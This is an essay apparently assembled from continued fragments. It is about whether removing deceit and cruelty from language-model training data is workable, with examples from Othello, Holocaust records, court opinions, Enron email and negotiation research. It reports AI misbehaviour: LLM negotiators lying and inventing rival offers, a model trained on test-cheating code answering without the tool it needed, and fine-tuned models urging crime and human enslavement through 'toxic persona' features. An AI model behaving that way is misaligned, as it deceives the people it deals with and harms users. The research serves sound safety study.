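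If an editor removed only the lines in which Iago deceives someone, much of *Othello* would stop making sense. In the long scene at the centre of the play, Othello declares that he loves Desdemona and, a few hundred lines later, leaves to find a way of killing her. The cut version would omit almost everything that changes his mind. When he later demands a handkerchief and hits her in front of a visitor from Venice, the reader would be as confused as Desdemona, who tells him that she understands "a fury in your words, But not the words". Cassio's story would also be hard to follow, because Iago talks him into the drinking that costs him his post and then advises him to ask Desdemona for help. In the last scene, Emilia would expose a lie that the reader had not seen Iago tell.

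A filter might not choose the right lines. Iago tells the truth when he is alone on stage, where he says that he hates Othello and explains how he will ruin him. His lies sound friendly. He warns Othello to "beware, my lord, of jealousy", which would be sensible advice from anyone else. A classifier that looks for hostile language would be more likely to cut the soliloquies than the lies. There is a case for cutting them, since villains' speeches activate the persona features that researchers have linked to misaligned behaviour in GPT-4o. But the soliloquies also let a reader, or a model, tell that the friendly advice is deceptive, and cutting them would leave the manipulation in the corpus without that explanation.

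*Othello* has already been cleaned up in *The Family Shakespeare*, which removed indecency rather than deceit so that families could read the plays aloud at home. Senate House Library credits the first edition, twenty plays published in 1807, to Henrietta Maria Bowdler. That edition left out about 10% of the original text, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Her brother Thomas published a larger edition in 1818, and the family name gave English the word "bowdlerize".

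Skinner (2011), in *A Critical and Historical Analysis*, compares passages of Thomas Bowdler's *Othello* with the original. Shakespeare's Iago tells Desdemona's father that she and Othello are "making the beast with two backs", which Bowdler changes to "together". A cut in the fourth act does more damage. Shakespeare's Iago claims that Cassio has confessed to lying with Desdemona, and Othello seizes on the word "lie" and repeats it until he loses control. Bowdler removed that exchange, so his Iago says that he does not know what Cassio did, and Othello immediately starts to rave about confessions and a handkerchief. Skinner points out that Othello now has to guess the accusation from Iago's hesitation. As a result, he seems less deceived and more unstable.

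Bowdler left most of the deception alone, and he explained why in a preface that Cambridge University Press has republished as *Othello* (2010). He wrote that the supposed proofs of adultery had to stay because no reader would want to make Othello guiltier by removing whatever gives "an appearance of truth to the suggestions of Iago". This is a serious difficulty for filtering one behaviour at a time. Removing the lies but keeping the murder would leave Othello killing his wife for no reason, making the play more cruel than Shakespeare's.

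Bowdler wrote that he could not remove all of Othello's bitter language without "destroying the Tragedy". He defended the play as a warning against jealousy and advised any family that still found it unsuitable to move it "from the parlour to the cabinet", where people could read it privately. The equivalent for a training corpus would be to drop the whole play. Skinner reports that Bowdler gave up on his own method for *Measure for Measure* and printed an existing adaptation by the actor John Philip Kemble.

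### Stories without villains

A developer might accept the loss of *Othello* and train on gentler stories. Some evidence suggests this would work, at least on a small scale. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Each story had to include three words drawn at random from a list of about 1,500. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, learned to write fluent stories several paragraphs long. Their stories were often more coherent than those of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on a much broader range of text.

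Models trained on *TinyStories* could also write kinder characters. In one test, models had to continue a story in which Tom serves soup to his friend Jane and she makes a face. GPT-2 XL had Tom scowl and the two of them shout at each other. A model with 28 million parameters, trained on *TinyStories*, had Tom apologise and bring her bread and cheese. This is a single example that the researchers chose, but it is the kind of change that advocates of cleaner training text would hope for.

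Some of the stories also work without a villain. In one, a storm brings the roof down on a girl's decorations. In another, two children argue about the shape of a sandcastle and compromise, and then the wind knocks it over. In a third, a dog wrecks a snowman. A story can evidently have fluent English and a simple plot without anybody lying.

The stories still need some trouble. To vary them, Eldan and Li asked for randomly chosen features such as a plot twist or a bad ending, and the list for a second version of the dataset included conflict. A twist works by letting the reader believe something false, although the false belief can be innocent, as with a surprise party.

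A bigger limitation is that Eldan and Li designed the dataset to cover only the vocabulary and factual knowledge of a small child. GPT-4 gave their largest model, with about 80 million parameters, nearly perfect marks for grammar and consistency within that world, but clearly lower marks for creativity than it gave GPT-4's own stories. Nothing in stories about soup and snowmen would help a model understand why the invented fraudster mentioned two neighbours who had "already joined", or why a widow might believe him.

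Developers could not collect such stories from existing books either, because many of the best-known stories for young children would fail a filter for deceit. The wolf gets into bed disguised as Little Red Riding Hood's grandmother, and Snow White's stepmother poses as a pedlar to sell her a poisoned apple. Developers would need an enormous number of gentle replacements, which in practice means having a language model write them, as Eldan and Li did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write harmless stories on request, but they had learned to write from ordinary text, including stories about deceit.

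## Finding the behaviours in history, journalism, law, negotiation advice and security writing

Historians, reporters and judges cannot leave out deceit and cruelty as a novelist can, because these things really happened and the purpose of their work is to record them. People who give advice on negotiation or security describe deceit so that readers can recognise it or know how much of it the rules allow.

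### History: evidence from the perpetrators

In May 1943, the SS commander Jürgen Stroop reported to Heinrich Himmler on his destruction of the Warsaw ghetto. In the Jewish Virtual Library's translation, *The Warsaw Ghetto*, Stroop credits his forces with "capturing altogether 56,065 Jews, i.e., definitely destroying them". He had photographs taken for an appendix and presented the report and photographs together as a commemorative album.

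Source filtering would drop this document before almost any other because its author was a mass murderer describing his own crimes, but it is also some of the best evidence of those crimes. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Combating Holocaust Denial* says that American prosecutors at Nuremberg wanted to convict Nazi leaders with their own words. Robert Jackson, the chief prosecutor, told the tribunal that he would not ask it to rely on the testimony of the defendants' foes, since "books and records" could prove every count. Another article by the museum adds that the prosecutors did not want to depend on personal testimony, which might have seemed biased.

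A corpus without the perpetrators' own records would contain only the kind of evidence that Jackson thought people might dispute. A model could still learn from a museum's summary that Stroop's men destroyed the ghetto, but it would be less able to explain how anyone knows this. The loss would be greater for crimes that fewer historians have written about, where the perpetrator's file may be most of the surviving evidence.

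A different kind of filter, a classifier that scores language, could easily remove survivors' testimony and keep the minutes of the Wannsee Conference. Marie-Claude Vaillant-Couturier told the Nuremberg tribunal about her experiences at Auschwitz. Testimony like hers describes what happened to the people Stroop counted, which his totals leave out, and it cannot do that without describing violence. The Wannsee minutes are much calmer, although they record a meeting in January 1942 at which Reinhard Heydrich outlined the extension of mass murder to 11 million Jews. Adolf Eichmann edited the minutes heavily, and they refer to the murders as the "Final Solution".

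Classifiers do react this way to old text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examined public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A toxicity classifier trained on modern web pages gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists did no better. In one collection of newspapers, "bitch" appeared often and always meant a female dog or other animal. The researchers then had Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, rate two million passages for violence and four kinds of prejudice. It flagged violence far more often than any prejudice and was very sensitive to any description of a violent event. The researchers set lenient thresholds for their own filter because they considered removing too much almost as damaging as removing too little.

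Old text also contains cruelty that its writers meant. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish writing published before 1918, much of it from the press. Given the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism. A model with 349 million parameters imitated a demographic study and invented its statistics, including 700,000 foreign Jews in a province whose total Jewish population it put at 82,000 three lines away. The opening "We are informed from Warsaw that" instead produced a birth notice.

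The developers kept the prejudice in the corpus because they built the models for historical research, and a historian who wants to know how the press of 1900 wrote about Jews needs a model that writes the same way. They also call the output a hazard, and think the risk depends on who can use the model and whether it comes with an explanation. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, similarly promises warnings and guardrails with future releases. Neither argument helps a company selling a general assistant, which has a reason to keep the evidence of past cruelty but much less reason to want a model that can reproduce that cruelty fluently.

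### Journalism: showing how the scheme worked

In December 1919, Charles Ponzi began borrowing money from people in Boston and promising them a 50% profit within 90 days. He told them he bought postal reply coupons cheaply in one country and exchanged them at a higher value in another. In the summer of 1920 the *Boston Post* investigated him, with help from the financial journalist Clarence Barron. Barron worked out that the business would have needed about 160 million coupons, but only about 27,000 were in circulation.

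The *Post*'s reporting has to include Ponzi's lie, because a reader who does not know what he told his lenders cannot see why the number of coupons matters. If an editor cut the lie, readers would have to take the accusation on trust. The same details could help someone design a better fraud, most obviously by choosing a business whose size nobody can check.

Investigations of abuse also have to explain the method, which often involves no violent language. In 2002 the *Boston Globe* showed that the Catholic archdiocese of Boston had moved a priest, John Geoghan, from parish to parish for years despite accusations that he had molested children. Each transfer was a routine administrative act, and the wrongdoing becomes visible only when a reporter compares the transfers with what officials knew at the time. A summary without the dates and assignments would tell readers that abuse occurred,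 but not how the institution allowed it to continue.

Reporting of this kind is hard for classifiers to label correctly. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it, and found more topical pages than toxic ones in web corpora. They wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and tested it on 491 pages that two specialists had labelled. For hate and violence, 73% of the pages GPT-4o labelled toxic were toxic, and it found 61% of the toxic pages. The researchers attribute the errors to "reporting" pages, which only relate what one person or group said or did to another.

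GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer. In the same category, HarmFormer found 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic, and only 59% of the pages it called toxic had that label. Most of its false alarms were again reporting pages, and it had been trained partly on GPT-4o's mistakes. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but developers still need a classifier that is cheap to run on trillions of tokens, and intent is harder to infer than subject.

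Old newspapers raise another difficulty, because a single page can carry an exposé of a fraud next to an advertisement for one. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted 16.3 billion tokens from the Boston Public Library's scans of newspapers from 1795 to 1930. Their software cuts each scan into separate items, about 56 on average, and classifies each item by type. They built it to make newspapers easier to search and to train on, but a developer could also use it to drop the advertisements and keep the articles from the same page. This is only a partial solution, because it would remove honest advertisements along with fraudulent ones.

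### Law: what courts withhold and what they keep

To win a civil fraud claim in most American courts, a victim has to prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement about something important and meant the victim to act on it, and that the victim did act on it and lost money as a result. A judge deciding such a case must match each element to evidence, so a careful opinion explains what the lie was and why it worked.

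Ponzi's scheme reached the Supreme Court as *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924). Chief Justice William Howard Taft's opinion recounts the false story about coupons, the promised profit and the thousands of people who lent money because of it. Ponzi started with $150 and took in more than $9 million in eight months. He invested none of it, so every new loan made him more insolvent. The Court held that lenders who had rushed to get their money back in the last days before his bankruptcy could not keep it, because Ponzi had mixed everybody's money together and the remaining victims had an equal claim to it. Without the account of the fraud, a reader would not understand why the Court made swindled people give back their own savings.

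Courts remove some information from their records, but their rules differ sharply from a toxicity filter's. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) collects about 256 gigabytes of legal and government text from 35 sources and compares the rules that apply to it. Most courts hide children's names, dates of birth and account numbers. American courts often let people who allege sexual assault use a pseudonym, and German judgments leave out all identifying information. These rules protect particular people from further harm and usually leave in the account of what the defendant did.

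The rules also depend on who needs the information. Henderson and colleagues found that about 26% of disability decisions by the US Department of Labor named a doctor, compared with 0.36% of those by the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Department of Labor's decisions concern workers' compensation, where fraud by doctors is more common, so the public has a stronger interest in knowing which doctor gave the evidence. A filter that removed every doctor's name would also hide the names of those who commit fraud.

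Professional rules in the United States, Canada and Britain forbid judges and lawyers from using slurs, but a judge in a discrimination case may quote a supervisor's slur as evidence. Henderson and colleagues point out that a word list cannot distinguish between these uses. They also tested four toxicity classifiers on sentences from famous Supreme Court cases. The cases included *Hunter v. Erickson*, which struck down a measure that made it harder for a city to pass fair-housing laws; *Loving v. Virginia*, which struck down bans on interracial marriage; and *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the notorious 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans whose ancestors had been slaves.

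| Sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* (1969): remarks that discrimination is not a danger from which majorities need shielding | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* (1967): quotes the law that made interracial marriage a felony | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* (1857): denies citizenship to a free Black man | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

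All four classifiers gave a higher score to the quotation in *Loving* than to the ruling in *Dred Scott*. A developer who deleted everything Toxigen scored above 0.6 would remove two decisions against discrimination and keep the one that imposed it. Across the Supreme Court's civil rights cases, the share of sentences the classifiers labelled toxic rose steeply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling legal segregation. Henderson and colleagues think many of those opinions quoted racist laws in order to strike them down.

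The scores also depend on how much text the classifier is given. When Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that the Toxigen classifier scored as most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one, the scores fell by about 56 percentage points. Some of the lower scores were right, because the context showed that a judge was quoting someone else. In other cases the sentence was plainly hateful and the classifier missed it because of the surrounding text. Filtering sentence by sentence therefore tends to delete quotations from court opinions, while filtering longer passages lets real abuse through.

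A language model in training faces a similar problem. Henderson and colleagues note that models such as RoBERTa could read only 512 tokens at a time. If a quotation filled most of that space, the model would learn from it as though it were not a quotation, because the phrase identifying the speaker lay outside the 512 tokens. Current models can read whole opinions at once, but the concern remains wherever a developer cuts long documents into short pieces before training, since a fraudster's letter may end up in one piece and the judge's comments on it in another.

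### Negotiation: deceit that the rules allow

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which states adopt with or without changes. Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. According to *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”*, from the legal education provider PLI, under an official comment on the rule, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact, by the accepted conventions of negotiation. Hope Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, says the rule permits "a degree of guile".

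The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* puts the limit for lawyers at a specific and verifiable false claim, such as misstating a cost. Suppose a client would accept $80,000 to settle a claim. If her lawyer tells the other side she will not take less than $120,000, the comment to the rule ordinarily excuses him. If he invents a $40,000 repair bill, he has broken the rule. Both statements would meet the definition of deception in *AI Deception*, because in each case the other side comes to believe something the lawyer does not, acts on it and pays more.

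The Minnesota Court Rules' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* is a teaching text that describes what it forbids. Its comments warn that a lawyer can misrepresent something through a statement that is partly true but misleading, which also explains how to mislead someone without lying. A lawyer who had never read the rule would be more likely to break it, and an assistant that had never read it could not tell a client what it forbids.

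The incentive to bluff comes from the structure of bargaining, as a little arithmetic shows. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, use the example of a bag of rice that a seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00 and a buyer could buy elsewhere for $2.00. Any price in between benefits both. Write $v_B$ for the buyer's true limit and $\hat{v}_S$ for the limit that the seller claims to have. If the two split the difference, the price is

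$$p = \frac{v_B + \hat{v}_S}{2}.$$

An honest seller claims $1.00 and gets $1.50. If she claims $1.60 instead, she gets $1.80. She can discover without having read about bluffing that every extra cent of exaggeration earns her half a cent, until the claim passes $2.00 and the buyer walks away.

Records of people bargaining contain a great deal of deception. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations in which two online workers divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each worker saw only their own point values for the items. The dataset records both workers' values, so a researcher can tell when someone claimed to want an item that was worth nothing to them. In 2018, He He and colleagues collected 6,682 conversations in which people bargained over goods from Craigslist advertisements. Both sides saw the advertised price, but only the buyer had a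 private target price. Deleting the bluffs from these conversations would make many of the replies unintelligible, because they respond to the bluffs.

Lewis and colleagues trained a model on conversations from a game and then rewarded it for winning points. It sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that it could give the item up later as a concession. The model was small, and nobody suffered any real harm in the game.

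Current language models also bluff when they bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, negotiate over cheap groceries against copies of themselves. Some agents could see the other side's price limit while the other side could not see theirs. GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, graded these informed agents' honesty on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant complete helpfulness. The informed agents' average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but found outright lies more often.

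The misleading messages did not give the informed agents an advantage. When the seller knew both limits, the buyer still captured between 58% and 70% of the available gain. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious offers and then conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything. They still finished ahead because the informed agents made softer opening offers and also conceded. It is also not obvious that the informed agents did anything improper by human standards, because the judge graded what they said about their own limits, and the comment to Rule 4.1 gives lawyers the most freedom on that subject.

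Some models went further than the comment would excuse. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, especially OpenAI's o4-mini, invented better offers from other people. It also found that 30% of human negotiators' strategies involved listening and sympathetic questions, compared with under 5% for every model tested. One negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) included a false claim about cost and ended without a sale, although the final price offered would have left both sides better off. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examined buyers in a simulated supply chain who knew more than the seller about their own demand. Buyers with high demand pretended to have low demand, at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, so that the seller would not charge them more. Buyers with low demand had nothing to gain from pretending to have high demand, and did so 1.3% of the time.

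We can't tell from these findings how much of the bluffing came from training text. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, with no reward for deceit as such. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when it trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as a seller. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money. Training for profit evidently made the model less honest. But Qwen3-8B had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody ran the same experiment on a model whose training text contained no bluffing.

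A filter for dishonest bargaining would have trouble under either view. "I can't go below $2.50" and "this cost me $2.50" may both be false, but Rule 4.1 forbids only the second kind of falsehood. To catch it, the classifier would need the price the seller paid, which is almost never in the text.

### Security: one description for attack and defence

Phishing is the use of false messages to get passwords, money or access from people. Public guidance on how to avoid it, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's advice to consumers, describes the kinds of story scammers use, including an invented problem with an account or an unexpected bill. Guidance for companies also covers how to defend against social engineering, which means manipulating employees into giving access, often by posing as a colleague or supplier.

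A warning about fraud tells readers which features distinguish a false message from a genuine one. Fraudsters need the same information, and any explanation that potential victims can understand, fraudsters can understand too. If a guide warns that scammers create a sense of urgency, a novice scammer learns that urgency works. If it tells readers to look for spelling mistakes, he learns to correct his own.

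Defensive guidance and criminal guides both describe how a trick works, but they overlap less in what else they include. Good defensive guidance tells readers to check a request through a separate channel and where to report it, neither of which is much use to an attacker. A criminal guide may include ready-made messages or lists of targets, which most people do not need in order to protect themselves. A developer can drop that material, like a phishing site, and lose little. Removing the description of the trick would leave the defensive guidance with little more than advice to be careful.

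Mendu and colleagues put security writing in a category called illegal activities. Material on security awareness and tutorials on ethical hacking, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, count as topical, while detailed guides to financial fraud count as toxic. GPT-4o did better here than on hate and violence. About 77% of the pages it called toxic were toxic, and it found about 77% of the toxic pages. At that rate, nearly a quarter of what the filter deleted would be text that a security team might want a model to learn from. But the test set had only 21 toxic pages in this category, so a few different judgements would have changed these figures noticeably.

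Filtering out this writing would hurt the people whom fraudsters target. In the invented fraud, a widow might paste the email into an assistant and ask whether the currency fund is genuine. The assistant can answer well only if it has learned that swindlers set deadlines and mention neighbours who have already invested. A model that hasn't learned this would treat the email as a friendly message offering an attractive rate of return.

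### Enron: fraud in ordinary business email

Most business correspondence is not about deceit, so it tests source filtering in a different way. Enron, a Houston energy company, collapsed in 2001 after accounting fraud and market manipulation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission seized a large volume of its email during an investigation and published part of it in 2003. *Still on Dial-Up* (Ball, 2025), by a forensic examiner who worked on the Enron litigation, puts the version that Carnegie Mellon University prepared for researchers at roughly half a million messages from about 150 employees. The Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* describes most of these employees as senior managers.

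Language models have trained on the Enron email. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, includes it as an example of how people write to each other at work. Ball wants lawyers to stop testing software on it because it predates smartphones and workplace chat, but he doubts that anything similar will replace it. Privacy law has become stricter, and companies that collapse now usually settle and get their data back. A developer who drops the Enron email would therefore struggle to replace it.

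Most of the people who wrote these messages were not criminals. Federal prosecutors charged roughly thirty former Enron executives. Even if all of them had mailboxes in the collection, about four fifths of the mailboxes would belong to other people, and those mailboxes also contain messages from assistants, customers, spouses and friends. Blocking Enron as a source would remove all these messages. Blocking only the convicted executives would remove their harmless messages, such as lunch plans, along with the fraudulent ones, and would leave copies of both in the recipients' mailboxes.

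The fraudulent messages are also hard to find by reading. Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief ran, and setting up a partnership produces drafts, approvals and requests for signatures, just as an honest deal does. In a California scheme that traders called Death Star, the company scheduled electricity to travel in a circle and collected payments for relieving congestion on power lines without relieving any. Each schedule looked normal by itself, so detecting the deceit required looking at them together.

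The format of the collection makes this harder. Klimt and Yang, in *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (2004), removed duplicates and software-generated folders, which cut the collection from 619,446 to 200,399 messages. About 62% of the remaining messages belonged to a conversation, but the median conversation had only two messages. A one-line reply agreeing to a plan may be the only surviving record of it. According to Ball, the regulator had also removed every attachment, so the spreadsheets and contracts that could show whether a statement was false are missing.

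The longest conversation that Klimt and Yang found in the Enron email corpus was a set of 1,124 almost identical messages in the deleted items of Kenneth Lay, the company's chairman. The senders used the subject line to demand that he donate the proceeds from his sales of Enron stock. Someone searching the corpus for wrongdoing by topic would find these angry messages long before the quiet ones in which people arranged the frauds.

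Human labelling could help, but it is slow. Berry, Browne and Signer (2007), in *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set*, sorted 4,936 messages, about 1% of the half-million-message version, by hand into 32 topics. Labelling deceit would be harder than labelling topic, because it would often require knowing what the writer knew as well as reading the message. Investigators and juries took several years to settle what a small number of people at Enron knew.

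Each kind of text would therefore lose something different if a filter removed the harmful conduct.

| Kind of text | How it contains the behaviour | What cutting it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators' records, such as Stroop's report | Reporting, by the person responsible | Proof in the perpetrator's own words |
| Survivors' testimony | Reporting | What happened to the people behind the totals |
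| Newspapers from before 1930 | Reporting and committing, often on the same page | Evidence of what people once printed and believed |
| Investigative journalism | Reporting | The reasoning that exposes the scheme |
| Court opinions | Reporting, with quotations from committing text | The facts to which the judge applies the law |
| Rules and advice on negotiation | Teaching, for use within limits | The line between posturing and fraud |
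| Records of people bargaining | Committing, mostly within accepted conventions | The claims that the other side is answering |
| Guidance on phishing | Teaching, for defence | The signs by which a victim could recognise the trick |
| Business email, such as Enron's | Committing, in a small and hard-to-find share of messages | Ordinary correspondence by people who did nothing wrong |

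## Tracing a model's harmful behaviour to the documents behind it

A developer who can't remove every text that contains deceit or cruelty will want to start with those that affect the model most. The obvious test is to retrain the model without a given document and see whether it behaves better, but repeating a pretraining run for each of several billion documents would cost far too much. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts. Some estimate how much each document contributed to a particular output. Others look for the parts of the model that drive the bad behaviour, then search for documents that activate them.

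### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one text would change if the model had trained without another. For a training document $z$ and an output $z'$, the score is

$$I(z, z') = g(z')^\top H^{-1} g(z).$$

Here $g(z)$ is the gradient, which measures how the loss on $z$ would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If training on either text would move the parameters in the same direction, training on $z$ probably made $z'$ more likely, and the score is high. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without raising the average loss much.

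For a large model, $H$ is too big to invert, so researchers use approximations. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), Grosse and colleagues were the first to use one on large language models, in 2023. From the examples they inspected, they concluded that the scores mostly reflected surface features of the text rather than its meaning, although larger models seemed to show more abstract connections.

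Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew which training sentences mattered. They removed the sentences that taught a grammatical pattern or a fact, trained small models with and without them, and kept the cases that only the model trained on all the data got right. They then checked whether the method picked out the sentences they had removed. For one pattern ("There are few cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the kind removed, compared with at most 35% for facts. The top sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France usually mentioned only one of the two names.

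Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the facts by less than four percentage points, so the models had evidently been getting much of their evidence from other text. Deceit is probably harder to isolate than a fact such as the name of a country's capital, because it has no fixed wording and a model can learn parts of it from innocent text. For example, a model could learn from a story about a surprise party that people can hide what they know.

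### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have learned more from smaller experiments where they control all the harmful text. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes including arguments for enslaving humans. Training on one narrow kind of bad conduct had made the model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

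Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, whose work on persona features came up earlier, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Models trained on correct advice did not behave this way.

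In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to estimate which examples of bad advice contributed most to a model's misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples before training made almost no difference. Deleting the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and deleting the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Deleting the fifth rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, had no significant effect, so the examples that looked most harmful were not necessarily the ones that contributed most to the misalignment.

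Other results from these experiments suggest that filtering would be hard. A random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, caused roughly as much misalignment as all of it. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer who traced the harmful documents for one model would have to repeat much of the tracing for the next.

However, these training sets contained only bad advice, whereas harmful text makes up a small share of a pretraining corpus. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, making 25% of the health advice bad was enough to cause mild misalignment, but 75% of the code had to be insecure.

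### Features and steering

An influence score doesn't explain what a model learned from a document. For that, researchers examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads a token. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the whole list by adding together a few patterns from a very large stock. These patterns are called features. In symbols,

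$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. Almost all the $a_i$ are zero. The autoencoder that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o has 2.1 million features and uses only 64 of them for any one token. Nobody tells it what the features should represent, so researchers work this out afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly.

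A feature may be active during bad behaviour without causing it. Steering tests this. While the model writes an answer, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha d_i.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If strengthening the feature makes a well-behaved model malicious, the feature helps cause the malicious behaviour. Changing it too much produces gibberish, so researchers usually accept only settings at which no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.

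Wang and colleagues compared feature activity in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that changed its behaviour most. Strengthening the one with the largest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

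The web passages that activate this feature most are usually quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers print three of these passages. In one, two Second World War German airmen joke about firing at mansions on a mountainside. Another is a news report on an Australian award for the year's most sexist remarks. A second feature responds to long passages of sarcastic bad advice, such as a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace. The writers of the news report and the mock guide were criticising the conduct they described, and source filtering would keep both texts.

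Fine-tuning on bad car advice may strengthen a toxic character because a model that acts more like one gives bad answers a higher probability, which lowers its loss on the training examples. Wang and colleagues checked this by steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, without any fine-tuning. Its loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening a character the model has already learned, along with that character's other habits.

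Lying seems to depend partly on a different feature. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that cheated automatic tests, it still scored 0% for general misalignment but was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it didn't have. They could produce the same behaviour by strengthening a feature that responds to conversations in which one character deceives another. Strengthening the toxic persona feature did not have this effect. A developer who found and removed all the text behind the toxic persona might therefore still have a model that lies.

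### A million web documents

Wang and colleagues looked at the passages that most strongly activated a feature mainly to work out what the feature represented. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the documents themselves, then tested whether these would make a model misbehave.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also fine-tuned a second version of each model on sound advice about the same subject. The versions trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time, and those trained on sound advice almost never did. In all four models, harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "jailbreaks", which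 are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity.

Vetter and colleagues then steered the sound versions with 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of them caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning the same model. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect. A selection shows how varied the 25 harmful features were.

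| Model | Text that the feature responds to | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Requests to act as an uncensored or evil assistant | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Grand, villainous declarations about power and destruction | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Descriptions of gaslighting and control in abusive relationships | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arguments that the end justifies unethical means | 16.3% |
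| Gemma 2 9B | Heists, assassinations and other secret missions | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Infidelity, especially requests for advice about it | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Disguises, bait and traps | 7.1% |

To find the texts behind these features, Vetter and colleagues took one million web documents from an open corpus, in equal numbers from 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they averaged the activation over all the tokens in each document and examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages.

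Many of these documents described villains, often fictional ones. Others were about domination and coercive control, and included first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes who presented their violence as self-defence. Most of the documents came from blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, or from fan pages about fictional characters. Much of this is depicting and reporting text, in the terms used earlier. A survivor's account of how her partner controlled her may activate the same feature as the partner's own messages would.

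Some features were spread across many topics. Those for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone on almost any subject, and for some features no topic supplied more than 10% of the top documents. An even spread across the 24 equally sized topics would give each about 4%. A developer could not remove the text behind such a feature by dropping a topic, let alone a list of sites.

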